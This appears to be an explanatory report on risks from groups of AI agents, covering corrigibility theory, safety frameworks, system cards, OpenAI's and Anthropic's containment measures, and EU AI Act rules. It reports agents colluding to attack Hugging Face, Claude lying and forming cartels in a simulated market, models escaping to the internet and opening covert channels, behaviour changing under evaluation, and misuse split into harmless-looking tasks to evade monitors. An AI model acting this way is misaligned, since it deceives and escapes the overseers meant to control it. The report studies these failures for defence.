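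Reputation systems let an agent check how a stranger has treated others. They only work if agents can be identified. Otherwise, an agent with a bad record could return under a new name or create several accounts to praise itself. If every account is tied to a verified principal, the system can count all of that principal's endorsements as one. Reid and colleagues also point out that the language models that summarise reviews give praise too much weight. They found no system in use that solves both problems.

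Liability gives principals a reason to control their agents. Dismissal and fines do little to deter an agent, so a person or an organisation has to be liable. In the server purchase, the marketplace's terms could set out in advance who pays for an order above the limit. Assigning liability in advance is much harder when harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, as when agents all switch suppliers at once. Reid and colleagues leave this question to lawyers, and binding law is a separate subject.

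Incident sharing has a useful precedent in the response to the Morris worm, which included a dedicated computer emergency team. Azhar (2026) recounts in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* that the worm infected about 6,000 computers within a day in 1988, roughly a tenth of the internet. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that have become public. They miss the failures that companies catch early and don't report for fear of harming their reputations, though these reports could warn others before anyone is hurt.

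### The argument for working on the environment

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) makes the case for a safer shared environment with a story about 100 fishing boats. A radio warning reports whales ahead, and 90 boats turn back. The other 10 carry on and return with a full catch, while the 90 have nothing, so fewer boats may turn back next time.

Bariach and Law worry that agents will face the same choice without the laws, reputations and social norms that restrain people. They accept that training individual agents to be safer is essential and makes the environment safer. But some agents will have different values or none, and well-behaved agents may lose business to them. Bariach and Law want as much investment in the conditions in which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

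The story depends on restrained agents catching fewer fish and on owners responding to that loss. An owner can replace a restrained agent with one that catches more, so restraint can disappear even if no agent changes its values. Fines or a quota would change the incentives for every owner at once, which training one company's model cannot do.

The Cooperative AI Foundation bases its argument on incidents such as an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude. One Claude agent divided the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and others carried them out. Safeguards that examined each task separately did not detect their combined purpose. Anthropic could, in principle, look for such patterns across its own service. If the hackers had spread the tasks over several companies' models, no single company would have seen enough of them to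 recognize the pattern.

The foundation also argues that training involves trade-offs. Agents that learn to work in teams may follow a group into misconduct, as OpenAI believes happened in the Hugging Face attack. Agents that learn to resist exploitation may become aggressive, and the foundation links such training to Claude's lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. The best behaviour therefore depends partly on whom an agent meets. More speculatively, the foundation predicts that rogue groups will tend towards ambitious goals, though it acknowledges that the Hugging Face agents had a modest one, to pass their test.

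### When agents accept correction alone but not together

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents is not always corrigible, even if each agent is corrigible on its own. Hammond works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, but others can check the proof independently.

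This proposal builds on an earlier model with one agent, which can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without approval is worth 2 on average. If the agent waits for a person who always judges correctly, it gains 10 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, for an average of 6. Waiting is better because the agent doesn't know whether the action is good and the person does.

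People make mistakes, however, and an agent that is fairly sure of itself may do better by not asking. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how erratic the person's decisions are. The agent is willing to wait if

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

If *σ* is 4 and *β* is 2, the limit is 4. An agent waits if it expects its action to be worth 3, and acts without approval if it expects the action to be worth 5.

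Suppose two agents each expect their own action to be worth 3, and either would wait if the other were switched off. But both actions together are worth 2 more than the sum of their separate values. If either agent acts, the other expects its own action to add 5, which is above the limit, so it acts too. Both acting without approval is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. This pair is not corrigible under the definition used by Agrawal and colleagues, which requires that it is an equilibrium for all the agents to wait, and that no agent strictly prefers something else to waiting in any equilibrium.

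If the values simply add up, each agent's action adds 3 whatever the other does, and both agents wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case, for any number of agents, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is. They call the result "knife-edge" because it can fail once the value of one action depends on another.

The main analysis covers two agents that choose at the same time, know each other's beliefs and receive the same payoff as the person. The failure depends on the person making mistakes, because with someone who always picked the best available option, waiting would never be worse than acting. Better human oversight would therefore help, as would changes to the agents.

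An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates a more competitive case that the formal model doesn't cover. Two countries' agents detect a threat to undersea cables. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Agent 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| Agent 1 is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

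If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait, because waiting gets it 5 and acting gets it 4. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither would do better by acting. But if each expects the other to act, both act and each gets only 3. These numbers are invented for illustration. If agent 1 thinks agent 2 will act with probability *p* and otherwise wait, acting is worth 4 − *p* and waiting is worth 6 − 4*p*, so agent 1 acts only if *p* is above two thirds. A trusted way for the countries to confirm that both agents are waiting could keep *p* below that level without changing either agent.

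The group result concerns agents that accept correction because they are unsure what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead ranks an agent's objectives so that safety comes before its task. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes, this approach does not rely on uncertainty about preferences, so the group result does not directly apply to it. Neither theory establishes how today's language models behave, since those models may not weigh their options as the theories assume.

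### Objections

Some people think all this effort is premature. The forum comment *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* attributes the problem to the individual agents, arguing that the Hugging Face attackers each cared more about their goal than about the law and that no group dynamic was involved. The claim about the agents' priorities is largely right, since most of them were already trying to cheat. But the claim that there was no group dynamic is hard to reconcile with how many agents joined once one had shared a method.

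Better models may remove much of the need for outside controls. A short warning protected most agents against mind viruses, and one developer can add such a warning faster than an industry can agree on an identity system. This approach works less well when agents cause harm by serving their principals faithfully. For example, making agents obey their customers more closely would not prevent a bank run.

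*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) favors a simpler rule that would outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport thinks people can supervise perhaps fewer than ten agents. A limit would have kept the Hugging Face attack from reaching the scale it did, but it would also prevent useful work by large teams of agents. It would not stop thousands of small groups with different owners from meeting on a forum. Regulators would still need much of the identity infrastructure to enforce the limit, because they would have to know which agents belonged to the same owner.

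Identity systems for agents threaten privacy. If every agent carries a permanent identifier, websites could combine their records and learn what the agent's owner reads, buys and asks about. The systems could also shut out people who lack official documents or who run their own agents without a commercial provider. Websites may also extend the checks to human visitors, because an agent that does not declare itself can use the pages meant for people.

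Cryptography can partly protect privacy when agents have to identify themselves. An agent can prove that its owner has enough money for a purchase without revealing the balance. Websites could also ask for stronger proof only when the stakes are high, so an agent might need to show that it represents a verified company to buy servers but not to read a public page. If the organization that issues the credentials keeps a list of who owns each agent, that list becomes a target for hackers and governments. Hiding more from the issuer also makes it harder to find the person responsible after an attack.

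Shared controls can also concentrate power. A marketplace that issues identities, keeps reputation scores and suspends suspicious agents could use all three against competitors. The danger grows if the marketplace also sells through its own agents. Reid and colleagues largely set aside this conflict of interest by treating the platform's agents as ordinary participants. Incompatible identity systems could also make it hard for customers to leave.

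For open environments, Reid and colleagues favour *polycentric governance*, in which several independent bodies run different parts of the infrastructure and participants choose to adopt common standards. This would make it harder for one company to control everything, but it would also make emergencies harder to manage. If a malicious tool spread through several directories, their operators would all have to withdraw it quickly. Reid and colleagues found no forum where the operators could agree on how to do this, and no clear legal protection for an operator that stopped other people's agents by mistake.

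## What frontier AI companies test for and disclose

AI developers can act on network-level risk without waiting for identity systems or shared rules, because they choose how to train their models, where to run them during tests and what to publish about the results. As of late 2026, the leading companies have detailed procedures for judging how dangerous a new model is, but those procedures rarely cover what several agents do together. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have added for groups of agents came in the months after the attack on Hugging Face.

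### Frameworks built around one model

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on when a model needs extra safeguards. The company picks a capability that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests each new model, and any that reaches the threshold must have those safeguards before the company goes further.

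The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

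Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Google DeepMind has used "Critical Capability Levels" for the same purpose since 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what such policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and internal and external oversight.

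OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company responded when a model might have reached one of its risk thresholds. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical hacking abilities. It already required monitoring of Astra's tool use in training and evaluations, and it extended this to all the model's other tool use. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work with Astra, and much of that work had to wait until staff moved it to better-protected systems.

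These thresholds all describe what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses "systemic" as shorthand for both catastrophic risk under a Californian law and systemic risk under EU law. Its processes also apply to models, whatever other systems those models are connected to.

Testing groups of agents could still fall under another element on METR's list, "full capability elicitation", which means that testers should not underestimate what a model can do. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a way into a protected system within its budget. A tester who runs it a few times will probably see it fail. If 300 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%, and if the copies can exchange messages, the others can then use the same route. Running the model hundreds of times separately would reveal the higher chance of success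 but not the effect of sharing the route. METR judged that a single agent would probably not have reached some of the results of the Hugging Face group, so a company that takes elicitation seriously has a reason to test groups even if it adds no new threshold.

OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". That wording could cover groups of agents, but OpenAI has not committed to a threshold for them.

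### System cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published when the model is released. In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that system cards contained almost no multi-agent evaluations. The two exceptions it named were some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated vending business.

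A capability test shows whether agents can work together when asked. The Arena also shows a propensity, what agents tend to do without being asked, such as fixing prices. The Hugging Face attack depended on both capability and propensity, but a high score for teamwork would not have shown that agents would work together to cheat.

The Arena results influenced training. According to the foundation, Anthropic traced the lies Claude told and the cartels it formed there to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8. The foundation reports that the behaviour disappeared, but Andon Labs' own results show only a decline. A test of one agent answering questions would probably not have exposed the problem.

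The foundation's count predates the cards for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so it doesn't cover them. Two Anthropic cards from September have the same emphasis as before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 opens with weapons, automated AI research, hacking and harmful requests. It uses ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, to measure hacking skill, and reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on it.

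Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarizes "agentic safety" tests of the model as a coding agent and as an agent that operates a computer, without the extra safeguards that protect Anthropic's products. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It resisted prompt injection, which is hostile text meant to redirect the agent, at least as well as Opus 5 in every reported evaluation.

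Another test in the card scored how well a model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training scored higher than Opus 5 and slightly lower than Mythos 5.1. The test measures the organiser's skill, but not how readily other agents would join in and invent evidence. Agents that did so caused much of the damage in the smear on Microsoft's platform.

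*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November card, lists the same headings: agentic safety, influence campaigns and prompt injection.

Single-agent results are still useful to network operators. The success rate of a prompt injection is an upper limit on *p*, the chance that an agent complies with a worm and forwards it. A forum's operator knows how many agents each post reaches and can use that limit to estimate whether a worm would spread. A card would be more useful if it also reported how often an agent forwarded the hostile text, because an agent can obey an instruction without passing it on.

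Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic examined this model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the awareness made the model more careful, the audits overstate how safe the model is in use. The problem could be worse in a test with many copies of one model. Copies that reason alike would probably all recognise the test, so the whole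 group might behave well only because its members guessed they were being tested.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes a periodic assessment of the overall danger from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on numbered claims, each with its own evidence. It separates pervasive misalignment, in which a model has a harmful goal in every situation, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Anthropic judges the expected harm from unknown, severe context-dependent misalignment to be low, but lists among the limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

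The Hugging Face attack was closer to the context-dependent kind, because agents misbehaved mainly when they were stuck on a task. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

The Cooperative AI Foundation considers the risk report generally thoughtful but thinks it underestimates correlated failure. Many of a company's agents work in the same codebase. If a file triggers misbehaviour in one agent, it could do the same in every agent that reads it, even if the agents never message each other. A reviewer who examined one session would see one small, odd failure when there might be a thousand. The foundation concludes that evidence that models lack a consistent harmful goal is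 good evidence against a long-planned betrayal but does much less to rule out a sudden change of this kind.

The argument's claim about scale is speculative. No incident so far has involved most of a company's internal agents at once, and agents with different tasks may react differently to the same file. But a company could test the claim with few resources by planting a suspicious file in a copy of its codebase, starting many agents on ordinary work and counting how many fail together.

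### Who tests from outside

METR tested Fable 5.1's ability to speed up AI research and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's own. It also contributed a report on the abilities of Mythos 5.2 to the November card. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) red-teamed the security of OpenAI's agent products. The tests covered the software and tools around the model as well as the model itself, but their purpose was to secure a product rather than to study interactions among many agents.

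Outside testers have also had trouble containing agents. OpenAI reports that at Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills, a configuration error let the models reach the public internet from a test environment that was meant to be offline. In the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, internet access was deliberate. More outside testing of groups of agents means more places where a group could escape, so testers need containment as strong as the developer's own.

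The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is still the most detailed outside account of a group of frontier agents. It began only after the agents had attacked another company, and no comparable account accompanies model releases.

### What OpenAI changed

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

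OpenAI paused such training again in September because a model had found another way onto the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the breach in 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for two and a half hours.

In both cases, the alarm worked better than the response. In June, staff traced an alert to the agents' message board but let the evaluation continue. In September, the mechanism for stopping the run failed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the June mistake, but they could not have fixed the faulty shutdown in September.

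OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI calculates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That figure probably overstates the monitors' performance, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve their detection of the same types of behaviour. The quick detection in September is better evidence because that event was new.

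OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. By November, OpenAI could halt research work faster. For research work in general, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

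The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. If the alert was severe, responders had another 30 minutes to show that it was false before they were expected to pause the activity. The whole process could take an hour, enough time for the Hugging Face agents to post about 400 messages on their main message board at their average pace over the first three hours. That would still have been fast enough to interrupt the later stages of the attack, which took most of a day. With faster agents, the time taken to decide matters far more than the last 35 seconds, which is a reason to make more of the stops automatic.

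Most of these measures would make sense even if OpenAI ran only one agent at a time. A few target groups of agents, and others affect groups indirectly.

| Measure | What it does | Bearing on groups of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training | Keeps models in training off the internet | Also removes public websites as places to leave messages |
| Fewer shared services | Removes vulnerable services that several research runs use | Closes channels like the package service that became a message board |
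| Tests of isolation | OpenAI's own models look for ways out, and for ways to communicate between separate tasks | The search for communication is aimed at groups |
| "Multi-agent alignment" | Trains models to distrust unauthorised instructions | Aimed at groups |
| Training to stop safely | Rewards models for reporting a broken or impossible task | Gives fewer agents a reason to seek help with cheating |
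| Monitoring and rapid halt | Detects and stops dangerous activity | Stops a whole group only if the order covers every run involved |

OpenAI's move to train its frontier models offline became public in October (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). One drawback is that a model that will later work on the internet has to learn from an imitation of it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company tested the new containment by having its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate across tasks that should have been isolated.

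The last finding comes from the closest thing in OpenAI's programme to a red-team test for network-level risk. Before the summer, an unplanned channel was discovered only because agents were already using it. Strong models are a sensible choice of attacker because they are likely to look for the same openings as the models OpenAI wants to contain. A more capable successor may find others, so OpenAI will have to repeat the test with each new generation.

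Multi-agent alignment is harder to judge because OpenAI has published no results for it. The company found that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with, and it is building training tasks that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. An agent trained this way might have ignored the "GO" that sent another agent back to attacking Hugging Face. For this to work, agents need to know who is authorised. A developer can tell them this inside one company, but on the open internet they would need identity systems that do not yet exist. Too much distrust could also make agents ignore useful warnings. Some of the OpenClaw agents protected themselves because one of them listened to another's warning.

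The monitors pose a similar difficulty. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family, so that one weakness does not affect both. It also warns against relying on an additional AI grader to train bad behaviour away. If colluding still earns a high reward, models may learn to hide it from the grader.

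### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power regulators have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that every frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation before it continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

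OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. A less rigorous safety case could still help with groups of agents. To argue that agents in separate tasks cannot cooperate, the writer would have to list every service the agents share and explain why they could not use any of them to pass messages. Anyone who did this before the May training runs would have had to consider the package service, even without imagining that agents would use it as a forum.

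### A thousand agents with an official channel

Anthropic took another approach in the autumn by letting a very large group of agents communicate under supervision. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that worked together on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had published the first such proof in September, which took dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher directing them and a special platform tracking the work. The larger team ran on an early version of Fable 5.2 and finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing it or a special platform tracking its work.

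Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 proved lemmas from the first project. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. The agents used roughly 2 billion output tokens, about a third as many as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

Each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access. The machine could connect only to a gateway, which passed requests to the Claude model, a shared code store and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the actions afterwards.

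The database served the same purpose as the unofficial message board did for OpenAI's agents. Because Anthropic provided it, agents could cooperate without breaking into anything, and their messages passed through a point the company controlled. An operator can search or close such a channel far more easily than it can find notes hidden in a package service. Agents could still misuse the official channel or open a second one.

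Using separate machines also kept agents from competing for computing resources. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

The project is good evidence that a large team of agents can do useful work under strict isolation, but weaker evidence that the controls would work if agents had more to gain by cheating. The theorem was provable, Anthropic had already proved it once, and a computer checked each submission, so an agent could not gain much by deceiving the others or the grader. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have had impossible tasks. A harder test of the same controls would include some unprovable statements and examine what the agents did when they got stuck.

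### Why companies start with the model

The companies' main reason for this order is that a developer can change its own model but does not choose what customers connect to it, which other agents it meets or what permissions it receives. A repair to the model also reaches every deployment, not just one network. Single-model tests are easier to repeat and compare, whereas just 20 popular models form 190 possible pairs, even before varying the tools, instructions or group size. A company also cannot set a sensible threshold for something it barely understands, and Anthropic acknowledges that, for agents in complex, real-world groups, "we know very little about how they behave".

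Critics accept that models need testing but doubt that this is enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation grants that testing one agent might, in theory, reveal the same bad behaviour as testing a group, but objects that it cannot show how a group would develop or what it could do. The same problem arises with misuse. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 got past safeguards because it was split into harmless-looking tasks. The foundation also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent separately fails against attacks divided in this way. Similarly, new safeguards that use a classifier to approve or block single commands could miss a plan spread across many agents unless another monitor examines their actions together.

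The argument from control holds for a stranger's forum or a customer's purchasing system, but it is weaker when the developer knows the models, tools and channels involved. OpenAI owned both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the service they used as a message board, and Anthropic built every part of the network that proved Fermat's theorem. Both companies also train or sell agents that delegate work to copies of themselves. In these settings, a developer could report in each system card how the same task turns out with one agent and with a group. The study of AI organisations led by researchers at Anthropic has already made that comparison for two Claude models.

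## The European Union's rules on systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act is the only major law that makes "systemic risk" a legal term. It entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Act requires the most advanced models to undergo the kind of testing that AI companies describe in their safety frameworks and system cards. But it assigns these duties to each model's developer, so it is hard to say who must deal with harm that several models cause together.

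### What the term means in the Act

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on a model and use it.

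The last condition is close to the general meaning of systemic risk, but the first is much narrower. In finance, a bank with a simple business can be a systemic risk because many others depend on it. EU law ties systemic risk to what a model can do, so the legal term overlaps only partly with network-level risk.

| Example | Network-level risk? | Systemic risk in EU law? |
|---|---|---|
| An advanced model helps someone make a biological weapon | No | Yes |
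| Advanced agents cooperate to break into another company | Yes | Yes, if their hacking ability made it possible |
| Simple pricing programs learn to keep petrol prices high | Yes | No, because they are not general-purpose models |
| A faulty update disables thousands of services that use one model | No | Doubtful, because the harm comes from dependence on the model rather than its capabilities |

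The last column gives one interpretation of the definition, and a court might read it differently. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns the uncertainty about such risks into a flexible legal category rather than resolving it. That flexibility makes it harder for developers to know what they must test. It could also let the Commission apply the term to groups of agents, if the models' advanced abilities contribute to the harm.

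### Which models it covers

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as

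*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. The two models would probably have similar abilities, but only the second developer would have to notify the Commission under the presumption.

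That developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, and the Commission then decides, as EY (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it about the model. Its criteria include the number of business users, and the Commission adds in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

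The threshold was meant to cover only a few models. In a 2025 statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance for developers said they had assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. The Commission can change the number, but the text in force in late July 2026 still used the original threshold.

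The threshold has a different weakness for groups of agents, because it counts the computation used to train a model, regardless of how many copies later run. A model just below the threshold stays below it even if ten thousand connected agents run on it. The Commission would then have to designate the model for the systemic-risk rules to apply.

### Four duties

Article 55 of the Act gives developers of these models four duties, which RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces:

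- They must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The first duty is to test "the model", so a developer could probably meet it by red-teaming one agent at a time. The second is broader. If customers use a model to run hundreds of agents that work together, the developer must assess any resulting risks that meet the legal definition of systemic risk.

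### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify a method, but the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets one out. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Other developers must show in another way that they meet the same duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

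Under the Code, a developer begins by listing risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It examines the nature and sources of each risk, decides which are systemic, and writes scenarios for how they could cause harm. Whatever it decides, it must always assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
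- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people.

Market crashes, price-fixing and shared outages are not on this list. A developer has to assess them only if it concludes that they are systemic risks of its own model.

The Code comes closest to network-level risk in its list of risk sources, which includes interaction with other AI systems and a model's tendency to collude, miscoordinate or conflict with them. Collusion, miscoordination and conflict are the three failure modes in the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues. But a source is only something to consider when analysing a risk. For example, a developer should consider whether its agents might collude to escape human control, but this does not oblige it to test whether they would form a cartel.

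Next, the developer analyses each risk. It gathers outside information (such as reports of past incidents), evaluates the model, works out how harm could arise, and estimates its probability and severity. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The rules list red teaming and simulation as possible methods, but the developer chooses which to use.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A developer worried about cartels could run its agents in a simulated market and require, say, that fewer than 1% of runs end in price-fixing. The Code therefore allows tests of groups of agents but doesn't require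 them.

If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The Code's eight examples of safeguards include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents, but a developer can comply without using any of these techniques.

The developer must carry out the full process at least before putting a model on the market, and it reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are a reasonable check on a test where every run is separate, but anyone who read five transcripts from the Hugging Face attack could easily have missed how hundreds of agents divided the work. The developer must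 also add any transcript that materially shaped its understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more, but both safeguards depend on someone suspecting that the runs are connected.

### Outside evaluators and incident deadlines

The Code also requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the model before release. A developer is exempt if it can show that the model is about as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

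After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms give evaluators more freedom to publish than METR had at OpenAI, but they require access only to the model. METR needed records of what many agents had already done, which an evaluator could not have reconstructed from the model alone.

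For serious incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines.

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

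The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model played a part in the incident. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Samwald and colleagues warn that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of the incident. This happened when OpenAI erased its agents' first message board.

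### Enforcement in December 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but the leading companies have since replaced most of their models from that period.

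The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 in its evaluation unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives an official figure of over 40 for the safety unit. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act did little about groups of agents. They postponed the obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They also changed who supervises AI systems, as opposed to models. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same corporate group developed both the system and the model inside it, except in some sectors that have their own regulators. National authorities still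 supervise most other companies that use AI systems. Two agents from different companies may therefore have different supervisors, even if they cause harm together.

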